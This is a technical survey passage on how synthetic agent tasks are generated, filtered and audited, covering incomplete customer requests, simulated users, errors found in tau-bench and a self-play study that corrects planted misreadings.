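Measuring pass rates is slow, especially in software engineering, where a single attempt can take tens of minutes. *ThinkPrior* (Sha, Zhai and Zhao, 2026) avoids some of this work when choosing among existing mathematics problems. A smaller model answers each problem 16 times in advance to give a first estimate of the pass rate. The method then averages U(p) over the values of p that remain plausible. This matters because an estimate of 50% could describe a task that the solver passes half the time, or one about which almost nothing is known. With groups of eight attempts, the expected chance of a mixed group is 99% in the first case and 78% in the second, if every pass rate is equally likely. Compared with starting from no information, the method cut the number of uniform groups early in training by 55%.

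Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, trained a model to generate tasks of the right difficulty without running a solver on each one. They had a solver attempt a set of generated tasks and used the results to train a probe, a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations on a task as input. For code puzzles, the probe predicts whether the solver would pass one to three of eight attempts. The generator receives a higher reward when the predicted probability is higher, and a penalty if the task fails basic validity checks.

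| Code puzzles, 3-billion-parameter solver | Solver attempts used | Generated tasks in the target band |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 10.1% |
| Training with the solver in the loop | 53,664 | 14.0% |
| Training with the probe | 22,592 | 20.0% |

In a software task where the generator plants bugs for a solver to fix, the share in the target band rose from 9.8% to 19.6% on code repositories that weren't used in training. That result comes from a single training run.

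The probes were only modestly accurate, scoring 59% to 66% where guessing would score 50%. The generator also learned to repeat topics. On the code puzzles, the share of tasks on the most common topic rose from 32% to about 74%. Rewarding tasks by the lower of two probes' scores reduced that share to 69%, but it also lowered the share of tasks in the target band to 17.3%.

Like the difficulty reward in *Tool-R0*, this reward can favour ambiguous tasks. In the code puzzles, the solver must infer a function from a short description and five input-output examples. If several functions fit, the solver may choose the intended one in only two of eight attempts, which would put the puzzle in the target band.

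## Terrarium, Trajectory2Task and StateForge: tasks that withhold information on purpose

Three systems from 2026 deliberately generate conversations in which customers leave things out, change their minds or ask for things the shop can't do. Real customers do all of these, and an agent trained only on complete requests gets no practice at asking or declining. The filters described so far treat an incomplete instruction as a fault.

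A request can omit information by accident or on purpose, and its wording doesn't show which. In the first section's example, "Return my latest order", orders 101 and 102 tie for latest. The gap is accidental if the verifier accepts only order 101, because the agent has no way to single out that order. It is deliberate if the task's author knows which detail is missing and the grader rewards the agent for asking about it.

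| What the agent does | Accidental gap: verifier expects 101 | Designed gap: grader expects a question |
|---|---|---|
| Returns order 101 | Pass | Fail |
| Returns order 102 | Fail | Fail |
| Asks which order the customer means | Fail | Pass |

### Removing a detail that the agent can't look up

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TERRARIUM*, built synthetic versions of 275 real apps, each with its own database and tools. For each base task, a model writes a request and a rubric, which describes the intended outcome and any forbidden side effects. Terrarium then makes some requests incomplete by removing or obscuring one detail, which must meet two conditions:

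- **Required:** the original goal depends on it, because a tool, the app's rules or the rubric needs it.
- **Unrecoverable:** the agent can't get it from the rest of the request, from a valid default or from tools that only read data.

Suppose the complete request is "Return order 102, which I don't need any more."

| Removed detail | Required? | Recoverable? | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
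| The reason for the return | No | – | Return the order |
| The order number, if 102 is the only delivered order | Yes | Yes, with `list_orders()` | Look it up and return the order |
| The order number, if 101 is also delivered | Yes | No | Ask which order |

Only the last removal produces such a task. The agent passes if it asks a focused question before changing anything, and fails if it guesses, changes the database or says it has finished. The episode ends with the question, so nobody has to answer it. Of Terrarium's 13,344 tasks, 4,477 are incomplete in this way.

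A mistake about whether the agent could find the withheld information with its tools would create a new fault in the task. If a tool did reveal which order the customer meant, an agent that looked it up and returned the right order would fail.

### Checking the task, the grader and the app together

Terrarium has an agent attempt every provisional task. A review then compares the agent's steps, the tools' outputs, the changes to the data and the grader's verdict, and assigns each failure to a cause:

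| Cause of the failure | Response |
|---|---|
| The agent made a mistake | Keep the task as it is |
| The request or rubric is faulty | Repair it and run the task again |
| The app or its data is faulty | Repair it and run the affected tasks again |
| The infrastructure failed | Retry |

Terrarium drops a task if the permitted repairs don't fix it. But it can accept a task that no agent has ever passed, as long as the review attributes the failures to the agent. A reviewing model that interprets the request the same way as the task writer could mistake a fault in the request for an agent error, and Terrarium could then accept a faulty task.

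Running several attempts without the missing detail would test more directly whether it can be recovered. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did this with tasks from existing benchmarks. It removed one or two details at a time from tasks set in a simulated software company, producing 233 candidates.

| What agents did without the detail | Candidates |
|---|---|
| Always failed | 146 |
| Sometimes succeeded, with varying results | 54 |
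| Always succeeded | 15 |
| Completed a different but valid task | 18 |

In 69 of the 233 cases, agents reached the original goal at least once without the missing detail. A model had already scored each detail for how much it mattered and how easily an agent could guess it, so such predictions can't replace actual attempts. Removing a detail can also create a different task, as it did in 18 cases. For example, "Find me all users between 18 and 34" is still a complete request without the age range, so an agent would have no need to ask a question.

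Consistent failure is weaker evidence that the detail was necessary, because agents often failed these tasks even with full instructions. Pu and colleagues have better evidence from the tool-use benchmark MCP-Atlas, because they chose only tasks that their reference models could solve. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 47% of the incomplete versions on its own and 78% when it could ask a simulated user questions.

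### Learning to ask, and asking too much

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with Group Relative Policy Optimization. Scores rose by an average of 18.3 points on τ²-bench and 10.9 on AppWorld. They also tested the effect of the incomplete requests with the 4-billion-parameter model. The last two columns come from the multi-turn part of the function-calling benchmark BFCL.

| Training tasks | τ²-bench | AppWorld | BFCL, standard tasks | BFCL, missing parameter |
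|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5% | 11.6% | 39.0% | 32.0% |
| Complete requests | 39.6% | 20.7% | 60.0% | 38.0% |
| Complete and incomplete requests | 56.8% | 23.8% | 47.5% | 41.5% |

Training on incomplete requests raised the score on τ²-bench, where the agent has to get information from a customer, by 17 points, but lowered the score on BFCL's standard tasks by 12.5 points. The model may have learned to ask questions when it didn't need to, since the right response to 30% of its sampled training tasks was to ask a question and stop. Another experiment fits this explanation, as scores fell on both τ²-bench and AppWorld when Wu and colleagues added tasks in which the agent had to request approval and then stop.

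Each BFCL column covers 200 tasks, and each model was evaluated once. The 3.5-point gain on requests with a missing parameter amounts to seven tasks and could be due to chance, but the loss on standard tasks is less likely to be.

### Grading changed minds and refusals

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory2Task*, start from tool calls that have already run, as Agent-World does for some of its tasks. One model explores the retail environment of τ²-bench, and another turns the recorded calls into a customer's request. The request can take three forms:

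| Request | Example | Correct behaviour | How it is verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | The customer gives the order number only if asked | Get the number and complete the return | Final database and required information match the recorded calls |
| Changing | The customer asks for a return, then prefers an exchange | Carry out the exchange | Same |
| Infeasible | The customer wants to cancel a delivered order | Check the order's status and don't try to cancel it | The agent makes every required call and no forbidden one |

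For ambiguous and changing requests, the recorded calls prove that the expected result is reachable. Unlike Terrarium, this system doesn't grade the agent's clarifying question, so an agent that guesses the right order without asking also passes.

Infeasible requests lack that proof, because a model writes the lists of required and forbidden calls. In one example from the prompts, the customer can't prove their identity and the agent must transfer them to a human, so an agent that politely declines without a transfer fails. If the company's policy doesn't require a transfer, the task has an unintended gap, because it fails agents for skipping a step the policy doesn't ask for.

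A model judge checked whether each task was realistic and matched its solution. Each of the 912 usable explorations was turned into all three kinds of request, and the judge accepted 473 ambiguous, 279 changing and 347 infeasible tasks. A person who reviewed 20 tasks agreed with the judge on 16. The judge had rejected three tasks that the person considered valid and accepted one that the person considered invalid. A sample of 20 is too small to estimate how many accepted tasks are faulty.

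Wang, Lu and colleagues then trained two small models to imitate 2,872 successful attempts at new tasks, including some ordinary ones. The "volunteered" column gives the results on the ambiguous tasks when the customer could offer the missing details without being asked.

| Model | Volunteered | Ambiguous | Changing | Infeasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47.7% | 25.9% | 48.3% | 39.7% |
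| Qwen3-4B, trained | 72.0% | 68.6% | 58.5% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.0% | 56.0% | 58.5% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 73.6% | 69.6% | 61.8% | 57.6% |

Before training, the smaller model scored 21.8 points lower when it had to ask for missing information. After training, the gap was only 3.4 points, which is good evidence that it learned to get that information. The 8-billion-parameter model also improved on the original τ²-bench, from 43.6% to 58.2% in retail and from 20.7% to 28.7% in airline, which wasn't in its training data. There was no comparison with a model trained on the same number of ordinary tasks, so the difficult requests may not explain all of these gains.

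On infeasible requests, the larger model learned what to avoid better than what to do instead. Before training, it made a forbidden call in 418 of 945 attempts and missed a required one in 351. Afterwards the numbers were 110 and 366. (These come from a published breakdown whose categories don't quite add up to the total number of failures.)

### Checking the instruction against the change

Fei, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *StateForge*, begin with a change to the database. They run a sequence of tool calls from a starting state S₀ to a final state S_g and record the difference:

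Δ = Diff(S₀, S_g)

A model writes an instruction for this change. An audit then checks that Δ contains every change the instruction asks for, and that everything in Δ was either requested by the user or a necessary consequence of the request. If the customer asks only to return order 102 but the recorded calls also updated an address, the second condition fails. The audit also checks that each description identifies one object and that the agent can obtain all the information it needs.

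StateForge rejects or rebuilds a task if the audit finds a missing change, an unrequested change, an ambiguous reference or a target that it can't reproduce. The audit addresses the incomplete instructions that survived Self-Challenging's checks. But Fei and colleagues don't report how many tasks it removed, so its effect is hard to judge. StateForge also excludes every task with no net change to the database, so declining is never the correct outcome.

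The 1,697 accepted tasks need 69 tool calls on average. StateForge collects attempts at them under three conditions:

- **Direct:** the agent receives the whole request at the start.
- **Progressive:** the agent receives the next part only when the database matches the target for the parts so far.
- **Recovery:** the agent receives the whole request, but a controller disrupts its work, for example by undoing a completed update.

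The progressive targets form a growing series, Δ⁽¹⁾ ⊊ Δ⁽²⁾ ⊊ … ⊊ Δ. A later request can add changes but can't reverse earlier ones, so these tasks don't cover customers who change their minds. The agent doesn't have to ask for the next part, because finishing the current one reveals it.

After imitation training, StateForge uses reinforcement learning with a reward based mainly on

R_goal = M / (N + U)

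where N is the number of changes in the target, M is the number the agent made correctly, and U is a penalty for other changes. If the target is to return order 102, returning only that order scores 1, returning 101 as well scores 1/2, and returning only 101 scores 0. Asking which order the customer means and then stopping also scores 0. This reward therefore suits complete requests, and StateForge uses only complete requests at this stage.

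The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-4B on τ²-bench and on the shopping part of DeepPlanning, a planning benchmark.

| Training | τ²-bench | Shopping |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 35.8% |
| Imitation, direct only | 80.2% | 40.8% |
| Imitation, direct and progressive | 84.9% | 43.3% |
| Imitation, all three conditions | 85.3% | 42.5% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 91.2% | 43.3% |

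Training the model to imitate only attempts at complete requests made it worse at customer conversations, and adding progressive attempts reversed the loss. This supports varying how the agent learns the goal, although the progressive attempts also enlarged the training set. Most of this model's gain on τ²-bench came later, from reinforcement learning on complete requests rather than from practice with withheld information.

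### When the simulated user makes up the answer

Terrarium ends the episode when the agent asks its question, so no answer is needed. In other systems, a language model usually plays the user, and it may not keep to the facts of the task. *ToolSandbox* (2024) describes a simulated user whose only goal was to postpone a reminder to 5 p.m. the next day. When the agent asked for more information, the simulated user made up the reminder's content.

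If the simulated customer invents an answer, the agent may never get the information that the task withheld on purpose. Suppose the customer should want order 102 but replies "101". An agent that asks at the right moment and follows the answer will leave the database in the wrong final state and fail. If this happens in a tenth of conversations, about 57% of groups of eight attempts by an agent that always asks will contain at least one such failure. These failures affect training like any other false negative.

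Simulated users can also reveal too much. According to *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), they tend to give complete information at the start and lack the uncertainty of real people. An ambiguous task then stops being ambiguous. Other simulated users reveal too little. *From Conversation to Query Execution* (2025) describes simulated conversations about health records that had to be run again. In 41.8% of the errors, the user left out a condition, and in 19.5%, the user ended the conversation too early.

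Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), who created τ²-bench, found that errors by the simulated user made the task impossible in 12% of the retail conversations they checked. Trajectory2Task uses the same framework, so the simulated user may have caused some of the failures on its ambiguous tasks.

Giving the simulated user less freedom seems to help. In *MultiVerse*, Yang, Gun and colleagues (2026) wrote a short list of hidden facts for each task. Their simulated user answers direct questions only from this list and declines all others. Human reviewers found that it followed its guidelines throughout 97 of 100 conversations. This reliability makes it much easier to attribute a failure to ask to the agent. In 29.5% of attempts at the tasks with missing information, the agent never consulted the user.

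The list must still cover everything the grader depends on. If the grader checks the refund method but the list omits it, the simulated user will decline to answer and the agent will have to guess.

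## The τ-bench family: errors found in tasks that had already been checked

τ-bench wrote its scenarios by hand, tried them on an agent and reworded them until it judged them unambiguous. Few generated tasks are checked that carefully, yet later audits still found faults in about half of the airline tasks. This makes the benchmark a good case for studying what careful checking misses.

### How people wrote and checked the tasks

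Yao and colleagues kept the tables, tools and policies simple to keep them consistent with each other. Because the grader compares the final database with a single expected one, each instruction had to allow exactly one outcome. They refined the wording by watching a GPT-4 Turbo agent attempt the task. For the reference solution, they could copy and edit the agent's calls, which was easier than starting from scratch.

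Much of the checking started from failures. Yao and colleagues inspected the retail tasks with low success rates. They also read 40 failed attempts by GPT-4o, traced four of them to typos or ambiguity in the instruction, and fixed those. But if a reference solution was wrong and the agent often made the same mistake, the task would have had a high success rate, and neither check would have drawn attention to it. Copying the agent's calls adds to this risk, because any mistake the editor overlooks becomes part of the reference. The researchers acknowledge that tuning the instructions with a single agent may have introduced some bias.

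### Wrong references, broken policies and past dates

In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues at Amazon (2025) reviewed every airline and retail task by hand because faults in the benchmark were obscuring differences between models. SABER is a safeguard that makes an agent ask the user to confirm before it changes the database.

| | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 50 | 115 |
| Corrected reference solutions | 24 | 18 |
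| Instructions without enough detail | 31 | 53 |
| Estimated highest achievable score | about 70% | about 92% |

A typical incomplete instruction has the customer pay with "the credit card" when the account has two, and the grader accepts only one. Yao and colleagues had tried to remove this kind of fault by naming the payment method.

One wrong reference involves the same order as the water-bottle return in the first section. The customer wants to exchange an item for the cheapest version, but the reference exchanges item 8069050545 for itself. The shop's policy requires an exchange to be for a different option, so Cuadron and colleagues changed the new item to 3609437808. Two other retail references also exchanged an item for itself. A program that compared the old and new item numbers would have found all three errors. Replaying the reference can miss them, because the tools enforce only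 some of the policy's rules.

In another task, the reference solution contradicts the policy. An airline customer complains about a delay but doesn't want to change or cancel the booking. The policy allows compensation only after a change or cancellation, yet the reference solution includes sending the customer a $150 certificate. An agent passes only if it breaks the policy by sending that amount, so training on this reward would teach it to ignore the rule.

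The repair removes the certificate, so the expected database is now the same as the starting one. The corrected task is fairer to agents that follow the policy, but an agent that does nothing will also pass, which is the weakness the first section described for refusals.

Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the airline tasks, part of a project that measures how reliable agents are, reports known problems in 24 of the 50 tasks. It links to SABER, which also corrected 24, so this probably isn't an independent count. But Princeton also reports that some requests refer to dates in the past, a fault that isn't in SABER's list of corrections. The airline's clock always shows 3 p.m. on 15 May 2024. If a customer asked for a seat on a flight that left on 14 May, for instance, the agent couldn't legitimately book it. An agent that noticed the date and declined would fail if the reference solution included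 the booking.

### Corrections that change nothing, or add new faults

At least seven of the 18 retail corrections should have no effect on grading by final state, because they lead to the same final database as before. Some allow independent changes, such as cancelling two orders, to happen in a different sequence. Others remove a calculation or replace one lookup tool with another. This may help explain why Cuadron and colleagues put the highest achievable retail score at 92%, or only about nine unsolvable tasks.

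Some of the other corrections are debatable. In one airline task, the customer says the airline has already approved a cancellation by phone. The original reference only looks up the booking, while the corrected one cancels it. Cuadron and colleagues say cancelling follows the policy, but the agent has only the customer's word for the approval. The original author may have wanted to test whether the agent would resist such a claim.

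Another correction removes a cancellation from the reference because the agent should first ask which of two flights on the same day the customer wants to cancel. Asking is sensible, but once the customer answers, the agent will cancel a flight, and the database will no longer match the corrected reference. A better repair would put the customer's choice in the instruction and keep the matching cancellation in the reference.

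When an instruction leaves a detail open, Cuadron and colleagues sometimes accept several outcomes instead of rewriting the instruction. In one task, the customer books a flight without saying how many free bags to include, and the new grader accepts either none or three. This works well when the customer has no preference, but otherwise the agent can pass without asking what the customer wants.

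### Scores before and after correction

Cuadron and colleagues tested three models on both versions, averaging three runs. These are the results without SABER's safeguard:

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |

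Correcting the airline tasks moved GPT-5 from last to first. The original scores were only six points apart, too close to rank the models on 50 tasks, while the corrected scores differ by up to 20 points. The faults seem to have hidden a real difference. They may have hurt GPT-5 most because a model that follows the policy closely will fail whenever the reference solution breaks it. But the gains don't come only from fixing errors. Adding details to an instruction can also make a sound task easier, because the agent has less to find out.

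Princeton simply removed the 24 problematic tasks. The best score was 58.8% on all 50 tasks and 83.1% on the remaining 26, and the average score rose from 44.4% to 62.0%. If both leaderboards cover the same 13 agents, those agents passed about 25% of their attempts at the removed tasks.

Agents pass these tasks too often for a repeated-solving filter to remove them reliably. A task with a 25% pass rate has a 90% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, and a 37% chance of meeting Agent-World's requirement of two successes in five attempts. The real pass rates must vary, since some tasks are probably impossible and others easy to pass. The filter would remove the impossible ones and keep those where agents often match a faulty reference.

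### Two more versions of the benchmark

τ²-bench, released in June 2025, kept the faulty airline and retail tasks. It also added a telecom domain in which a program generates the tasks. According to Sierra's *Benchmarking agents in collaborative real world scenarios*, the generator replaces laborious manual writing and ensures that a program can verify each task. Completing a task always leaves a measurable change in the simulated system.

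Sierra, the company where Yao and colleagues created τ-bench, corrected all three domains in τ³-bench. Barres, the lead author of τ²-bench, dates that release to 18 March 2026, 21 months after τ-bench. Sierra fixed wrong expected actions, clarified ambiguous requests and tightened the grading. The telecom tasks needed fixes too, even though they could be verified automatically.

Many of the fixes came from an audit by Amazon, and several came from Anthropic. Both companies develop models, and developers have more reason to investigate a task their model fails than one it passes by luck. Users of the benchmark may therefore find over-strict graders more often than lenient ones. Sierra's tighter grading suggests, though, that its team looked for both.

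### When the calls work but the request doesn't

Newer benchmarks generate much more of each task, and people still find faults after the automatic checks. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents deal with angry, anxious or otherwise emotional customers. Its generator works from a graph of tools, as Agent-World's does, but people check the graph before the generator produces any tasks. The generator samples a sequence of tool calls, fills in real records from the database, and has a model turn the result into a customer's request.

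Each task must have a concrete goal, enough information and a reference solution that runs, and it must agree with the company's policy. Singh and colleagues confirmed the reference solutions by replaying them and used a model to decide unclear cases. They then reviewed all 580 test tasks by hand and found that 101, or about one in six, needed correction.

Replay runs only the calls, so it misses most problems with the request's wording, such as an ambiguous "my latest order". A person can find these problems by reading the request and looking at the account.

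People can also help distinguish hard tasks from broken ones. Singh and colleagues had a person use the tools to attempt selected tasks that every model had failed in every trial, and the person completed them. This is better evidence of whether a task is broken than another model's failure, but it covers only the selected tasks. A request could still be ambiguous, since the person may have chosen the expected reading.

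Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *GroundAct*, rejected a larger share of their material. They generated text-based environments in which an agent moves objects, uses tools and works with other agents. To avoid impossible tasks, one program first lists the actions that are feasible in an environment, and a model writes tasks based on that list. The results then go through three checks:

1. Automatic validators look for inconsistencies, and correct 87.6% of the errors they detect.
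2. Trained annotators check whether the instructions are clear and the tasks feasible and solvable.
3. An agent with full knowledge of the environment replays the solutions.

Of the 2,100 scenarios, 1,500 (71.4%) passed. The share of faulty tasks could be much lower than the 29% of scenarios rejected, because each accepted scenario contains about 11 tasks. If a single bad task were enough to reject a scenario, a fault rate of 3% per task would produce the same result. The annotators applied the criteria consistently, with an agreement of 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They could still have made the same mistakes, as can solvers who agree.

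### Models that compare the parts of a task

People who write a task know the intended solution, which can make it hard for them to notice what the instruction leaves out. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, think that this explains many of the errors that survive human review. Their system BenchGuard gives a language model the instruction, the reference solution, the grading code and a description of the environment, and asks it to look for contradictions. It sorts faults into four categories, with 14 subcategories:

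| Where the fault is | Typical faults | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Wrong logic, data or format | An exchange of an item for itself |
| Grading | Checks that don't match the request, or wrong tolerances | The instruction asks for chemical formulas in a standard notation, but the code looks for drug names |
| Instruction | Missing details, contradictions or impossible requests | "The credit card" when there are two |
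| Environment | Missing software, wrong paths or too few resources | A program that the task requires isn't installed |

When a fault could belong to either the instruction or the reference solution, BenchGuard attributes it to the instruction. Tu and colleagues reason that reference programs usually come from existing code and are more complete, while authors tend to forget to state their assumptions in the instruction. This default suits programs with undocumented steps, but it could lead to the wrong repair when a τ-bench reference solution breaks the policy.

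BenchGuard was first tested on ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that nine subject experts had helped review. BenchGuard found 12 faults, and the benchmark's creators confirmed all of them. In one, the instruction names one data file but the reference solution reads another. These results don't show how many faults BenchGuard misses, because the list includes only faults it found.

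A better test used 50 tasks from BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark. Experts had independently revised 17 of them, and Tu and colleagues divided the revisions into 24 issues.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 alone | Five models together |
|---|---|---|
| Issues matched exactly | 13 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Findings reported for the 50 tasks | 66 | 383 |
| Cost | $5.98 | $14.38 |

Using five models greatly improved coverage but produced nearly six times as many findings to review. On the revised tasks, 38.7% of Opus's findings matched an expert's issue exactly, and 67.7% matched at least partly. These percentages understate the precision because the experts missed some faults. For example, one reference program silently drops two samples that the instruction never mentions. All five models flagged this, but the experts' revision didn't address it.

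Most of the unmatched findings were much less serious. Tu and colleagues sorted all 272 and considered only 24 to be strong candidates for real inconsistencies, and these 24 involved five separate problems. The sorting took less than an hour, so the extra findings are manageable for 50 tasks. At the same rate, a training set of 100,000 tasks would produce more than half a million unmatched findings.

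Auditing a task can cost several times as much as generating it. The audit cost about 29 cents per task with all five models, while generating a task in Agent World Model cost less than ten cents. Reusing instructions with several databases, as SynthAPI does, would spread the cost of auditing over more tasks.

### An audit of 34,285 tasks

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to 168 benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.7 inspected the files for each task and rated any problems it found as major if they made the task unsolvable, or minor if someone with enough expertise could get around them.

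| Subject | Tasks audited | At least one major issue | Minor issues only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3,060 | 13.2% | 8.1% |
| Coding | 5,041 | 14.1% | 14.2% |
| Agents and tool use | 3,337 | 20.6% | 20.3% |
| Medicine | 4,014 | 41.5% | 13.3% |
| Safety and alignment | 3,900 | 42.2% | 15.7% |
| All nine subjects | 34,285 | 25.7% | 15.1% |

Human reviewers examined 56 of the major issues. They fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%. The auditor also misses problems. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had independently fixed 21 issues, and an audit that could read recorded attempts found 14 of them, or 67%, close to the estimated 69% of faulty candidates that Firefly's judge rejected. (After Terminal-Bench had changed 28 tasks for version 2.1, none remained unsolved.)

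If these two rates applied to every benchmark, the false alarms and missed faults would roughly cancel out, since 25.7% × 0.73 / 0.67 is about 28%. This check is rough because the reviewers judged individual issues rather than whole tasks, and the two rates come from different benchmarks and kinds of audit.

The types of issue fit what happened with τ-bench. In mathematics and science, where a program can compare answers, unclear instructions caused about two thirds of the issues. Precise grading accepts only the reading in the reference, so any gap in the wording matters more. In safety, where models often do the grading, about half of the issues concerned the grading.

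Removing flagged tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs, and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. Higher scores alone don't prove that the removed tasks were broken, because scores would also rise if the auditor had mistaken hard tasks for faulty ones. A manual review provides better evidence. Reviewers checked 25 major issues that the auditor had found in SWE-bench Verified using recorded attempts, and fully confirmed 92% of them.

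On eight benchmarks, an audit that could read those attempts flagged 8.5% more tasks with major issues than one that read only the task files. On average, the file-only audit found 53% of the major issues that the other found. Some faults, such as software that has changed since the task was written, show up only when an agent attempts the task.

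## Self-play with a planted misreading: when running the code confirms the mistake

Audits find faults in finished tasks, but they rarely show how a fault arose. In *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) deliberately trained a small model to misread two phrases, had it write and solve its own tasks, and measured whether the misreadings went away.

Qwen3-4B-Base learned to read "at most n" as "fewer than n" and to count "the k-th smallest" from zero, so that "the 1st smallest" meant the second-smallest value. One version of the training used 500 examples of each misreading in each of two formats, and a weaker version used 100. Afterwards, the model misread "at most" in 92% of test answers (75% with the weaker version) and "k-th smallest" in nearly all.

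Each round of self-play then had five steps:

1. The model receives 3,000 requests for tasks on set topics. For each, it writes a one-sentence specification, a program that implements it, and one call to the program.
2. The task gets an answer key, which is the study's name for the reference answer.
3. The same model attempts each task eight times. It sees the specification and the call but not the program, and has to predict the output.
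4. The filter keeps a task if between one and seven attempts match the key.
5. The model trains on up to two matching solutions per task, and the trained model starts the next round.

Chauhan and colleagues compared taking the answer key from the output of the model's own program with taking it from that of a program that the original model, which didn't have the misreadings, wrote for the same specification. In a control run, the model trained on no tasks about either phrase.

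### One task at three gates

Suppose the model writes the specification "Return how many prices are at most n" and the call `count([40, 70, 25], 70)`, with the prices of the three orders from the first section. The right answer is 3, and the misreading gives 2. Before this task can directly correct the misreading, it has to pass what Chauhan and colleagues describe as three gates:

- The two readings must give different answers. They do here, because one price equals the limit. With a limit of 60, both readings would give 2 and the task would teach nothing about "at most".
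- The key must differ from the misreading's answer. The model's own program counts prices with `x < n`, so its output is 2 and the task fails at this gate. The original model's program uses `x <= n`, and its output is 3.
- The solver must sometimes produce the key. This depends on the eight attempts:

| Attempts | Key from the model's own program (2) | Key from the original model's program (3) |
|---|---|---|
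| All eight answer 2 | Eight match, so the filter drops the task | None match, so the filter drops the task |
| Seven answer 2 and one answers 3 | The model trains on the answer 2 | The model trains on the answer 3 |

With the same specification and the same attempts, the source of the key alone decides whether training rewards the misreading or the correction.

### What running the model's own program confirmed

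In the first round with the stronger planting, a script could check 431 of the "at most" tasks. The key from the model's own program matched the misreading on all of them. Two further audits, covering 871 tasks, gave the same result.

The table shows how often the model, after three rounds, correctly answered test items where the two readings differ. Chauhan and colleagues ran each planting with two random seeds.

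| Run | Before self-play | Own program's key | Control | Original model's key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger planting, seed 0 | 3% | 0% | 2% | 58% |
| Stronger planting, seed 1 | 3% | 1% | 2% | 28% |
| Weaker planting, seed 0 | 5% | 2% | 4% | 23% |
| Weaker planting, seed 1 | 5% | 3% | 4% | 29% |

The result for the model's own program is almost true by construction, as Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge, because running code that contains `x < n` can't expose the misreading. The wrong keys all err in the same direction, so they don't cancel out as random mistakes might. DeepSeek's repair loop has the same weakness, because a solution and a verifier that both contain `x < n` will agree.

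When the answer key came from its own program, the model with the weakly planted misreading misread "at most" more often than before, in 83% and 88% of answers. In the runs with the strongly planted misreading, the rate fell to 81%, but other wrong answers replaced the misreadings.

The original model's key raised the share of right answers in all four runs, and the share reached 88% after six rounds in the one run that continued. The gain ranged from 18 to 55 percentage points, so four runs can't establish how large it usually is. The key failed on 6% to 12% of the audited tasks because the original model's program treated each number as an object with a price attribute and crashed. This did little harm, since no attempt matches a crash and the filter removed those tasks.

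### A correct key that the solver never matches

The other misreading mostly persisted even with a correct answer key. In the first round with the stronger planting, the original model's program gave the right answer on 395 of 428 checkable tasks about the k-th smallest value, but the planted model almost never gave that answer. If one attempt in a thousand were right, about three of the 395 tasks would have a match in eight attempts. One task about this phrase actually passed the filter in one run, and four did in the other. After six rounds, the rate of misreading had fallen only from 100% to 96%.

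Group Relative Policy Optimization would have the same difficulty. A repeated-solving filter would discard these tasks as broken, although most were sound and the solver was wrong. More attempts, hints or worked examples from another model might start the correction, but Chauhan and colleagues didn't test this.

The number of admitted tasks doesn't fully explain when a misreading becomes less common. In a separate run, the zero-based counting dropped to 61% by the fifth round. The model had trained on only eight such tasks when the drop began, and two of them had wrong keys. The researchers don't know why this happened.

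### Why execution did correct mistakes about Python

Qwen3-4B-Base already made some mistakes about Python before any misreading was planted. It usually rounds 54.5 to 55, but Python's `round` takes halves to the nearest even number and returns 54. It also often drops the fraction in integer division with a negative number, giving −3 for `-7 // 2`, while Python rounds down and returns −4.

In this half of the experiment, the model wrote short programs and predicted what they would print. The table shows how often its answers reflected each mistake after three rounds, in two runs.

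| Source of the key | Rounding | Division and remainders |
|---|---|---|
| Before self-play | 61%, 62% | 41%, 42% |
| Running the program | 4%, 4% | 10%, 6% |
| The model's stated answer, if running the program confirms it | 16%, 19% | 5%, 17% |
| The model's stated answer, unchecked | 67%, 42% | 36%, 23% |
| Control without such tasks | 37%, 56% | 33%, 39% |

Running the program works here because the mistake is in the model's prediction of the output, not in the code. A model that expects `round(54.5)` to be 55 still writes `round(54.5)`, and Python prints 54. But the "at most" misreading determined which comparison the model wrote. The solver also gave the right answer often enough for many of these tasks to pass the filter.

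The same distinction should apply to tool use. A failed call can correct a model that wrongly expects `return_order` to accept a pending order, but if the model misreads "latest", it returns the wrong order and the tool reports success.

### Right at the limit, wrong just below it

After training with the original model's key, the corrected model increasingly made a new mistake, which was to include the next price above the limit. With the earlier prices of $40, $70 and $25 and a limit of $69, it would answer 3. Both readings of "at most" give 2, so the planted misreading would not cause an error here. One of the model's solutions lists "4, 5, 9, 6, 13, 9, and 17" as the prices that are at most 16.

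Chauhan and colleagues measured this with 50 test items in which no value equals the limit. In the run with the largest correction, the share of answers that were too high rose from 7% to 38% after three rounds and 46% after six. In the other runs it reached 18% to 24%. The error was most common when the next value was exactly one above the limit, and it never occurred when every value was below the limit.

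The training tasks didn't rule out this mistake. Of the 10,924 "at most" tasks in the runs with the original model's key, only four had a list that didn't contain the limit. In the rest, the correction amounted to "count the values equal to the limit as well", which fits both the right rule and the rule "count up to the nearest value at or above the limit".

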